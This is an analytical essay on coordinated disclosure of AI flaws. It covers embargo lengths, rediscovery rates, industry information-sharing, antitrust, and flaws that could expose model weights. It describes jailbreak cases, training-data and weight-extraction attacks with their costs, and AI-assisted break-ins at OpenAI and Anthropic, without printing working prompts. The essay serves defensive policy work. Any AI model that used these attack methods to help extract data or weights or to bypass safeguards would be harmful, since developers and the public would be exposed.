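Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has reported how vendors responded to its deadline. It compared bugs reported against the same target over seven years and found that one vendor had become 40% faster to respond (Google Project Zero, 2019). Another was issuing security updates twice as often. These are the team's own examples, and vendors had other reasons to improve over those years. The team does seem to have convinced vendors that it would enforce the deadline, since it granted extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases. Two of the exceptions were Spectre and Meltdown,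 processor flaws that stayed private for 216 days.

### From 90 days to 30

Google (2015) called 90 days a "middle-of-the-road" deadline when it extended Project Zero's practice to the rest of the company. It argued that attackers invest considerably more in finding flaws than defenders do, so when Google finds one in a prominent target, the most skilled attackers often already know about it.

In 2021 Google Project Zero added 30 days for users to install the patch, and the rule became known as "90+30". Its *90+30 policy* set a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers were already exploiting, with a three-day grace period.

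On 13 November 2026, Google Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

Project Zero attributes the change to language models. The models help attackers find flaws, and they make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw during an embargo. They also help attackers turn a patch into a working attack so quickly that the team now treats the time needed as roughly zero. Waiting a month after the patch to publish details therefore hides little from attackers. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors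 over whether each one counts as fixed.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that vendors Project Zero consulted warned that a sudden change could expose unfixed flaws, make them put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones, or lead some vendors to stop trying. The long transition addresses the first warning better than the other two. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that software maintainers will eventually burn out and give up. The economic model has the same limit, since a deadline helps only while the vendor can respond to it.

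Other finders have chosen different clocks.

| Finder | Time allowed for a fix | Wait between fix and details |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, from 2028 | 30 days | None beyond the deadline |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days if serious, otherwise 45 | 30 days |
| OpenAI | No fixed time | No fixed time |

The Anthropic row comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* and covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other organisations' software. Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix severe flaws. Project Zero refuses to do this because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to discover a flaw. That is true, but expected harm also depends on the damage a flaw would cause, so a vendor with limited staff has good reason to fix the severe ones first.

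OpenAI sets no fixed dates for disclosure. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI's systems will probably find more complex flaws, which may need more time and closer cooperation to repair. But under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI may publish a flaw without the vendor's consent if the vendor does not respond or has not acted "with appropriate diligence". Testers who have signed the confidentiality agreement for OpenAI's biology bounty do not have the same right if OpenAI fails to respond or act.

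### How often a second person finds the flaw

An embargo is safest when nobody else is likely to find the flaw before the embargo ends. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often somebody else does.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined about 200 flaws for which a private group had built working attacks. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris counted duplicates among more than 4,000 reported flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are independently found again within a year.

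Much of the gap comes from which flaws and rediscoveries each study covered. The RAND flaws came from specialists who wanted attacks that would last, so they may have been unusually hard to find. Ablon and Bogart counted a rediscovery only if someone made it public, so they missed anyone who found the flaw and kept quiet. Herr and his co-authors studied popular products that many people were searching at once, often for a reward, and their records included duplicates that the public never heard about. Neither figure is a rate for software in general, and neither shows how many of the second finders were criminals.

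If the chance of rediscovery stays constant over time, a yearly rate converts easily into a rate for an embargo. With r as the share of flaws that somebody finds again within a period of D days, the share that somebody finds again within t days is:

1 − (1 − r)^(t/D)

If people find 15% of flaws again within a year, they find about 4% again within 90 days (1 − 0.85^(90/365)). Suppose instead that they found half of all jailbreaks again within 30 days, and half of the remainder in each 30 days after that. They would then have found 87.5% again within 90 days.

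| Rate of rediscovery | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (Ablon and Bogart) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 15% a year (lower figure from Herr and co-authors) | 0.3% | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| 50% in 30 days (assumed, for jailbreaks) | 15% | 50% | 87.5% |

The last row uses an assumed rate. At the two software rates, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 prevents very few rediscoveries, so the main reason for a deadline is to hurry the vendor. At the assumed rate, rediscovery would make secrecy ineffective within weeks.

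Even for software, the constant rate is only a simplifying assumption. Herr and his co-authors found that 13.9% of the Android flaws had a second finder within 60 days, 20% within 90, and only slightly more than 21% within 120. The 90-day figure is five times the 4% calculated above. Discoveries may cluster because people search the same product with the same new tool, and people have little reason to report a flaw after the vendor has fixed it. A short embargo can therefore be riskier than a yearly average suggests.

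AI tools have probably raised these rates since 2017. According to ITPro, Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that it was seeing more rediscovery as models improve. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company's bug bounty now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. But this count would grow with the number of people submitting reports, even if each flaw were no easier to find.

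TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* mentions an experiment in which GPT-5.5 and other public models found some of the flaws that Anthropic had credited to its restricted Mythos model. The experiment was run under controlled conditions, and searching millions of lines of unfamiliar code may be harder. Attackers are at least trying to find flaws and exploit them. In November, Google's threat researchers found an exposed server holding an attacker's system for researching flaws and turning them into weapons, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

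To measure how often jailbreaks are rediscovered, developers would have to record when each report arrived, which earlier reports used the same technique, and when the patch went live. They would also need a rule for what counts as the same technique, because the rate will look low if they count every wording as a separate jailbreak and high if they count a whole class as one. Bounty records alone would miss attackers who report nothing. To find them, a developer could search its old logs for each newly reported technique and count how often it was used before the report, which no vendor of downloadable software can do. The totals would not reveal how the jailbreaks work.

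### Reasons for shorter and longer embargoes

The 90 days allowed for software flaws included time to distribute the patch. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, described a delay between one company having a patch ready and the companies that build on its product adding it to their own. The developer of a hosted AI model can patch it without this delay. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to build and install a classifier against the technique Amazon reported, so a 30-day embargo would have been long enough in that case. Thirty days would also be long enough for a leak through the programming interface, like the one OpenAI and Google closed in 2024, because the developer can tell at once whether the change worked.

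The first difficulty with short embargoes is that patches for jailbreaks are often incomplete. If the embargo ends only when the flaw is fixed, the finder and the developer can argue indefinitely about what "fixed" means, an argument Project Zero no longer engages in over ordinary software. Setting a date in advance avoids the argument, but variations of the jailbreak may still work when that date arrives.

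A flaw that affects several developers isn't fully fixed until the slowest of them has fixed it. Suppose a technique works on five companies' models, and each company independently has an 80% chance of blocking it within 30 days. The chance that all five have blocked it by then is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The companies may also start on different days. Longpre and colleagues found that 8 of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed coordinate to some extent with other organisations, but that recipients don't pass reports on by default, so the finder has to contact every company.

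No embargo is long enough to protect the unpatched copies of an open-weight model, so the finder has to decide which details to withhold permanently.

In the economic model, threatening to publish a flaw also works badly against a developer that bears little of the loss, and carrying out the threat mainly hurts other people. The victims of a weapons jailbreak are seldom the developer's customers, so its share of the losses may be very small. Suppose the share in the earlier example is a hundredth instead of a tenth. Without a disclosure deadline, the developer would now patch on day 300. If the flaw became public on day 30, the developer would still wait until day 95, and attackers would have 65 days to use it. The best deadline in that case is day 95, although society would still prefer a patch on day 30.

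Publicizing the delay is a better threat, because the harm falls on the developer. Project Zero has tried a version of this. Under the trial Willis announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publicly names the vendor, the affected product, and the date the deadline expires. It releases no technical details and nothing it thinks would materially help anyone find the flaw. The trial's main purpose was to alert companies that build on the faulty product, but it also lets outsiders see how long a vendor takes.

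A similar notice about a jailbreak would be somewhat riskier. Attackers already assume that a large program has undiscovered flaws, so they learn little from hearing of one more. But if they hear that one company's model currently gives detailed help with chemical weapons, they learn which model to attack. The notice could leave out the subject and the model's version and still start a public countdown.

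### How long AI flaws have stayed private

Researchers have handled AI flaws in several ways. The table compares four cases.

| Flaw | Who heard first | Time kept private | What became public | What developers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data extracted from ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI | 90 days from the report | The full technique | The particular prompt |
| Many-shot jailbreaking, 2024 | Other developers and academics | Not stated | The technique and test results | Anthropic reduced its success |
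| Skeleton Key, 2024 | Other developers | One to three months after testing | The technique and an example | Microsoft added filters to the models it hosts |
| Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak, 2025 | Developers with a channel he could find | At least ten months | Results and a general description | Newer Claude models resist it, though the cause is uncertain |

In the first case, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that they could make ChatGPT repeat text it had memorised in training, some of it personal information, and got more than 10,000 passages for about $200. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November, exactly as is the custom for software flaws. They also warned that stopping one attack doesn't remove the weakness, because the model still held the memorised text. Ninety days was enough time to stop the attack but would not have been enough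 to remove the weakness.

Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking in April 2024, after warning its competitors. The technique worked on its own models and on theirs. In one test, Anthropic's filter cut the success rate from 61% to 2%. Microsoft tested Skeleton Key on seven models from six companies in April and May 2024, reported it to the other developers, and described it publicly in late June. Both finders were large developers with contacts at their competitors, which probably made it easier for them to arrange a short embargo than it would be for an outsider.

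Barton-Cooper, one such outsider, came across his universal jailbreak in September 2025 while working on tools to detect misbehaving AI agents. It took him two or three hours to make it reliable on one model and about three days to confirm that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried. He began reporting it that month. When he eventually published, he gave success rates and a general description, withheld the prompt, and offered a private report to developers and government institutes.

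By then he had tried the jailbreak on 23 models with 179 forbidden requests. It failed on Anthropic's newer models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave harmful answers in every category, and it worked almost every time on several open models. Grok models had become much more resistant, perhaps because xAI acted on his report, though xAI never properly answered it and nobody has confirmed the reason. These results are hard to verify independently because they depend on an automated grader and a prompt that few people have seen.

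Withholding the prompt also didn't keep the idea secret. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous and prolific jailbreaker, independently developed a similar jailbreak and published it soon after Barton-Cooper found his. This was a case of rediscovery during an embargo, though one case can't establish how often that happens. In July 2026 Pliny, who usually posts jailbreaks for anyone to use, claimed to be withholding a universal one, but this is unverified. A withheld jailbreak puts pressure on developers only if they believe it exists, so anyone who withholds one should let a developer or a government institute test the prompt in private.

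### A rule for choosing the date

This evidence could support a rule that flaws stay private for 30 days by default. Anthropic's patch for the Amazon technique shows that a developer can meet that deadline, and disclosure practice for software is moving towards it. No study has tested the 30-day figure for jailbreaks, and better data on rediscovery could change it.

1. Before signing anything, she checks whether the agreement lets her publish at all.
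2. She reports the jailbreak on the same day to every developer whose model it works on, and gives them all the same date. She allows 30 days, or up to 90 if a developer shows that it has to retrain the model itself.
3. If attackers are already using the jailbreak, she allows seven days before warning the public that it exists. She still leaves out the technique.
4. After a week, she announces which companies have a report from her and when the deadline expires. She leaves out the subject if it would guide attackers.
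5. On the deadline, she tries the original prompt and several reworded versions on every affected model. If all of them fail, she publishes a general description of the technique.
6. If some still work, she publishes only the fact that the flaw remains open, takes the details to a coordinator or a government institute, and grants one extension of 30 days. A second extension needs a reason that the coordinator accepts, since a developer that can always get more time has no deadline.
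7. She keeps the working prompt private for good if it gives serious help with weapons of mass casualty, or if it works on an open model that is capable enough to be dangerous.
8. If someone else publishes the technique first, she tells the developers immediately and ends her embargo on whatever is already public.

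## What do developers tell one another, and what do rivals learn?

A developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model can protect the public by warning its competitors, who may warn it in return. But it also has a reason to keep quiet, because a warning helps competitors that spent nothing on finding the flaw. Outside finders don't compete with the developers, though they have to trust several competing companies to keep the flaw secret.

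### One flaw, several developers

AI companies train their models on similar text and often use similar safety training, which probably explains why some jailbreaks work on models whose developers share no code. If Zou's estimate for attacks on agents is a guide, a developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model should expect some competitors' models to have the same flaw.

Longpre and Appel write that researchers who report a flaw often tell only one developer and leave out the others it affects. Even a careful researcher may be unable to list them all, because companies often build models into their products without telling the public. They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would also send reports to suppliers of training data, sites that distribute models, and makers of apps, and would handle developers' requests for a longer embargo.

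Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each has a 2% chance of leaking the report during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and 64% with 50. That is a reason to limit who gets the working prompt. For app makers, for example, a description of what to watch for could be enough.

Vulnerability information can also leak through coordinators. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases from 2003 involving CERT, now called CERT/CC. A security company, Next Generation Software Services, cut its ties with CERT, complaining that it had passed the company's vulnerability reports to third parties, including potential competitors. Separately, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details on a public mailing list.

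Developers of hosted models should all hear about a jailbreak on the same day, because a company that heard first could patch its model and then advertise that its competitors were still vulnerable. The companies that host an open-weight model may need the jailbreak prompt more urgently than its developer does, because they can still add a safeguard.

Each developer can patch its hosted models as soon as it is ready, without waiting for the others, as long as none of them describes the technique before the agreed date. Attackers learn little from a patch to a hosted model. Someone who already has the prompt may try it on another developer's model, but the patch doesn't reveal the prompt to anyone else. A patch to an open-weight model reveals more, because anyone can compare the old and new weights.

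### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

Leading developers already have a private channel for such warnings. In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

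The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws, including jailbreaks and attempts to corrupt a model's training data
- threats, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Companies may use what they receive only for safety and security, which includes improving safeguards, testing models, repairing their own systems and planning for incidents. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, but it gives few details. The limits on use are probably hard to enforce, since an engineer who learns how a competitor's classifier works can't forget it when designing a commercial product.

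Members of the Frontier Model Forum began by telling one another about work they were about to publish or had just published. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions several jailbreaks from Anthropic, and OpenAI's reports on malicious users. By February 2026 members had also exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum planned a trial with developers outside its membership.

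In May the Frontier Model Forum reported that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Outsiders can't check this because the Forum's updates don't give the number of jailbreaks shared, the time between discovery and warning, or the share of recipients that fixed the flaw. One member could be supplying nearly all the information while the others only read it.

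The Forum argues that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to regulatory duties. That may justify keeping individual reports confidential, but publishing annual totals of these reports would not reveal any jailbreak or whose model it broke.

### What competition law allows

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, restricts agreements between competitors because such agreements can raise prices or limit output. A warning about a jailbreak does neither, but company lawyers may still worry about regular private meetings between the largest AI developers. Lawfare argues that the perception of legal risk can be enough to deter cautious companies from cooperating.

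American companies faced the same uncertainty about sharing information on cyberattacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress passed a law with an explicit exemption the next year, but according to Just Security, it doesn't cover the present risks from AI. The two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and getting either agency's opinion on a specific plan can take months.

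Accounts differ on how much antitrust law limits what developers tell one another. In April 2026 Hindustan Times carried a Bloomberg report, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, later testified that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Both accounts could be true if the companies exchanged signs of distillation without planning a joint response.

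In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. He also wanted competitors to coordinate on slowing development. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

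The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspected companies of seeking barriers against new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few large companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

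Much of this disagreement is about release dates and the pace of development. Mondaq places exchanges about model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques close to the cybersecurity sharing that the agencies accepted in 2014, so existing law probably allows one developer to send another a jailbreak. An agreement to delay a model is much closer to an agreement to limit output. The remaining uncertainty about sharing matters most to small companies, which can't afford a legal review of every warning.

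The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill two U.S. senators introduced in July, would give companies a defence against lawsuits over such exchanges. They would have to prove they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. Recipients would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information. Price-fixing and exchanges of price or cost information would remain illegal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before jointly delaying a model.

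The bill covers AI that substantially helps someone develop or deploy chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. A jailbreak that only helped with ordinary fraud would probably fall outside its protection. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* strongly supports the bill, but its authors had advised the sponsors. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that in September Bloomberg cited a source who said the bill had become part of an annual defence bill.

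### Why each company prefers to withhold

Even if sharing is clearly legal, it may not be in a company's interest. Suppose companies A and B each discover a different jailbreak every month, and each jailbreak works on both models. A warning saves the recipient $5 million in emergency work and bad publicity. Sending one costs the sender $2 million, because it may damage the sender's reputation, expose its defences and strengthen its competitor. The table shows each company's monthly gain in millions of dollars.

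| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 2, B gains 5 |
| **A withholds** | A gains 5, B loses 2 | Neither gains |

Whatever B does, A is $2 million better off if it withholds, and the same is true of B. If both withhold, neither gains anything, although each would have gained $3 million if both had shared.

Repeated dealings can change the result, because each company can stop sharing if the other does. Suppose there is always a 90% chance that the exchange will continue for another month. Honest sharing is then worth $30 million to each company on average (3 ÷ 0.1). A company that takes warnings and sends none gains $5 million a month until its partner notices and ends the exchange. If m is the chance of being noticed in any month, cheating is worth:

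5 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × (1 − m))

Cheating is worth about $18 million at an m of 20%, which makes honesty more profitable, but over $34 million at 5%. The break-even point is about 7%, and a real company's m might be lower because its partners can't see which jailbreaks it has withheld. An auditor with access to each member's internal list of flaws could make cheating easier to detect.

Gal-Or and Ghose studied the problem with a more detailed model. Two competing firms choose how much to spend on security, t, and how much of their security information to share, s, which runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. They then set their prices. These choices change the demand for firm i's product, when its competitor is firm j, by:

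tᵢ − k·tⱼ + d·tⱼ·sⱼ − gᵢ

The firm's own spending attracts customers, while its competitor's spending draws some away, and k determines how many. The third term is the benefit from what the competitor shares, and d measures how much customers value that cooperation. The last term, gᵢ, is the loss of customers if the firm's own disclosures leak, which grows as the firm shares more.

A firm that shares information bears a direct cost and gets no direct benefit. It may still share, because the information makes its competitor's product more attractive. The competitor can then charge more, which lets the firm raise its own price too. But each firm gives its own leakage costs more than twice the weight they would have if the two firms chose a common level of sharing to maximise demand. Firms that decide separately share less than they would if they maximised their joint profit, and even that joint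 level is lower than would be best for society.

The result depends on d being positive, since otherwise neither firm shares anything. Customers may well care about a prompt injection that exposes their files, but stopping strangers from using a chatbot to make a nerve agent gives them less reason to choose it. For weapons jailbreaks, d may therefore be close to zero, and firms would have the least incentive to share where the possible harm is greatest. Gal-Or and Ghose also count only benefits to firms and their customers, so the shortfall would be larger if they included other victims.

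They found another obstacle to sharing information when security costs rise with sales, because the information can lower a competitor's cost per sale and let it cut prices. This could apply to a classifier that checks every request, since learning of a more efficient design would save a competitor money on each one.

The model is theoretical, and Gal-Or and Ghose called for empirical studies of real sharing organisations. The model also leaves out motives that could explain why the Forum's members share, such as employees' concern about weapons or the fear that one company's disaster will bring regulation for everyone.

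### What a report gives away

Swire's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats a company's security and competitive motives as largely independent. A disclosure can therefore be good for security and bad for business, or good for both, as when an open standard attracts customers. The two motives apply differently to each kind of information that a jailbreak report can contain. The values in the table are judgements rather than measurements.

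| What a competitor learns | Commercial value | Needed to fix its own model? |
|---|---|---|
| The working prompt and how often it succeeds | Low | Yes |
| That the sender's model has the flaw | Moderate until the patch, as a sales argument | No |
| The design of the sender's safeguards | High if unpublished, since it could save months of research | Seldom |
| Training examples and experts' test questions | High, since specialists' time is expensive | Helpful, but not essential |
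| Share of ordinary requests refused | Moderate, because it shows what customers put up with | No |
| Test results for an unreleased model | Very high, but falls after release | No |

The prompt is the most useful part of a jailbreak disclosure for defenders, and one of the parts that reveal the least to rivals. A developer can retrain its classifier from a single example without knowing how the sender's classifier works. A coordinator could also remove the sender's name. Fear of losing trade secrets is therefore a weak reason to withhold a jailbreak, but a better reason to withhold a full test report.

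Warnings about dangerous capabilities are harder to separate from commercial secrets. If a developer tells its competitors that its next model can find vulnerabilities that no other developer's model can, they learn what is possible and roughly how far behind they are. The developer could wait until release to warn them, or describe the danger without giving scores.

### Defences that some companies haven't copied

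Developers have already published much that their competitors could use, including Anthropic's papers on its classifiers. Yet the hundreds of universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro relied on techniques that other developers already defend against, according to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

SpaceXAI's absence from the Forum might explain part of its poor result, but Google DeepMind had belonged to the exchange for more than a year, so membership evidently doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. Google may have received useful warnings and decided that acting on them would cost too much or block too many harmless requests. Or the Forum's members may have shared little that applied to these attacks. FAR.AI measured only whether attacks succeeded, so we can't tell from its results which explanation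 is right.

These results suggest that companies learn too little from each other, or at least act on too little of what they learn. The danger that a competitor will copy a safeguard seems small by comparison, and such copying benefits the public. More private sharing would help most with new, unpublished attack techniques. For well-known ones, a public ranking may help more, because it gives customers a reason to ask why one company's model fails where another's doesn't.

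### Competitors as finders

Competitors can also look for flaws in each other's models. They employ people who know how safeguards work, and they have a commercial reason to search hard. Amazon's report on Fable 5 was useful because it led Anthropic to build a new classifier. But it also shows the danger of such reports, since it led to export controls that kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, during which competitors, including Amazon, could sell to its customers.

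Amazon's motive is unknown. Both Amazon and Anthropic belonged to the Forum, which had a confidential channel for this kind of finding, but it is unclear from public accounts whether Amazon used it before its chief executive called the Treasury Secretary. If companies expect competitors to take flaws to the government first, they may restrict competitors' access to their models and share less about their own weaknesses.

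A competitor's report deserves the same attention as anyone else's if others can reproduce it. The competitor should give the developer its full evidence before officials or at the same time, and run the same test on its own models. According to Moussouris, Amazon's paper covered three models, all Anthropic's. Results from Amazon's own Nova models would have given officials a comparison on the first day.

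## How are flaws that could expose a model's weights disclosed and fixed?

A developer that learns of a jailbreak late can still stop the next person from using it. But if an attacker has copied the weights, he still has the model after the developer fixes the flaw, and he can run it without the safeguards.

Stealing a model's weights may be expensive, but no patch can stop the thief from using them afterwards, just as no patch can stop people from using an open model they have downloaded. The thief can also sell copies or post the file online, which would give the model to people who could never have broken into a data centre.

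A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, but it does not become less dangerous. If it can help someone make a pathogen today, it will still be able to do so in ten years. The developer may not notice the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

Flaws that could expose a model's weights need to be fixed faster than most jailbreaks, because a single thief who steals the weights during the embargo causes the whole loss at once. A jailbreak does its harm gradually, by allowing some more harmful answers each day it stays open.

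### Who can fix the flaw

The weights can leak through the developer's own computers, through software that many companies share, or through the interface that customers use.

| Where the flaw is | Who can repair it | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers and accounts | The developer | Usually nobody |
| Shared software that runs models | The software's maker | Every company that uses the software |
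| An interface that returns too much | The developer | Customers who relied on the old output |

A bug in the developer's own servers is the simplest to handle, because the finder tells one company, which can fix it without waiting for anyone else. Outsiders may never hear of it, since OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to problems on its own servers.

Flaws in shared software need the full process of coordinated disclosure. In 2025 the security company Wiz found flaws in Triton, an Nvidia program that many companies use to run AI models. An attacker who combined these flaws could have taken over a server and stolen the models on it. Wiz told Nvidia in May, and Nvidia published a fix in August. Each company that used Triton then had to install the fix, so Nvidia could not have protected them by fixing the flaws quietly.

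When one developer's interface has a leak, competitors that offer the same features may have it too. The best-documented case dates from 2024.

### The leak of 2024

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that a paying customer could work out part of a model's weights from the output of OpenAI's and Google's interfaces. They recovered the last layer, which turns the model's internal signals into a score for each possible next word or word fragment. They also learned the model's width, which is the number of values it passes from one layer to the next. Developers keep the width secret because it hints at the model's total size.

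The table gives their costs for four of the five OpenAI models they tested.

| Model | Cost of learning the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model that Carlini and colleagues used to check their method, it holds about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. They saw no obvious way to recover the rest and no immediate practical use for the part they had recovered. But nobody had previously extracted any precise information about the weights of a deployed language model.

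The researchers who extracted details of OpenAI's models asked the company for permission first. OpenAI confirmed that their results were correct, and they then deleted the data. For the two GPT-3.5 models, they learned only the width, which they kept secret at OpenAI's request. They did not extract the last layer of those models, in order to protect the weights. They published the widths of the older models, which OpenAI had retired.

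The researchers disclosed the attack to every service they knew to be vulnerable, and also to several that were not, because a variation of it might work there. They published in March 2024, after OpenAI and Google had changed their interfaces.

OpenAI and Google adopted defences of the kind Carlini and colleagues suggest, but it is unclear how much these raised the cost of the attack, because the paper gives no price for it after the changes. They calculated that the attack was ten times cheaper for a customer who could use two optional features together. A ban on combining them would have raised the cost of extracting babbage's last layer from $12 to $120, still too little to deter anyone, and the cost of extracting GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's from about $2,000 to $20,000. Removing one of the features would have stopped the attack, but customers had legitimate uses for it.

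Finlayson and colleagues found the same flaw at about the same time. Carlini and colleagues thought this meant malicious people would probably have found it too, which they saw as a reason to publish. The timing suggests that keeping the flaw secret would not have protected the interfaces for long.

### Two break-ins in 2026

Unlike the 2024 researchers, three researchers from Hacktron AI, a small security company, entered a developer's computers in July 2026. According to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, they began on 23 July with a bug in Discourse, an outside service that hosts OpenAI's public forum. A second flaw, in OpenAI's own sign-in system, let them get from the forum into employees' ChatGPT accounts. Through one of these accounts, they could read files in OpenAI's main code store and suggest changes to them.

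Hacktron used a version of Claude with looser restrictions on hacking, which Anthropic offers to qualified security practitioners. Hacktron said it reached OpenAI's code less than 72 hours after its first discovery, in an account quoted in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that the work would have taken two to three months without AI. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI.

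These figures allow a rough estimate of the attacker's cost. At $200 an hour, three people working eight-hour days for three days cost $14,400, and the AI brings the total to about $17,400. Two months of the same work without AI would cost about $192,000. Both estimates exclude any earlier failed attempts. Criminals may be able to make the same saving, since Mint reports that the security firm ThreatDown found illicit access to such specially enabled accounts on sale for as little as $800.

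Discourse fixed its flaw on 25 July, the day it received the report. OpenAI fixed its own in about 14 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. OpenAI limited what a forum sign-in could open and cancelled the affected sessions. Hacktron published its account about seven weeks later, in September. OpenAI's users had nothing to install, but there was good reason to wait because other organisations run Discourse on their own machines and needed time to update it.

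The weights were probably not in the code store. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told Mint's reporter that the store held the company's algorithmic secrets, but they didn't think it held the weights. OpenAI later said the weights were not there, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Outsiders can't check either statement. The secrets are valuable even without the weights, because they could help a competitor or a foreign government train a better model.

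Nobody knows how much further an intruder could have gone. Hacktron proposed a harmless change to a documentation file as proof of access, and stopped when it realised that it could reach sensitive data. OpenAI did not accept the change, and its own review found only "limited reads" of private material. An attacker would have kept going, perhaps by trying to get a malicious change past the reviewers. Good-faith testers have to stop early, so their reports show that an intruder could get in, but not whether one could have reached the weights.

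The second break-in was at Anthropic. Cathedral, a new security company, told Anthropic in early October that it had reached some of the company's sales, personnel and IT systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's staff tried for a few days and failed, and that its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents reached salaries, meeting transcripts and internal messages, but Anthropic said they did not reach its source code or model weights.

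According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic switched off the affected services until their makers confirmed that the flaws were fixed. The makers' names remained secret for security reasons. This secrecy protects customers who may still be vulnerable, but it also leaves them unable to tell whether they are exposed.

The two companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral answers that it kept its access to a minimum. Cathedral sells security services, so it gains from an alarming report, while Anthropic gains from a mild one. Alex Stamos, who examined the findings, thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

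The dispute over undisclosed activity matters more for weights than for most data. If a tester leaves out part of what he did, the developer can't be sure that he didn't copy the weights, and it can't undo the copying if he did.

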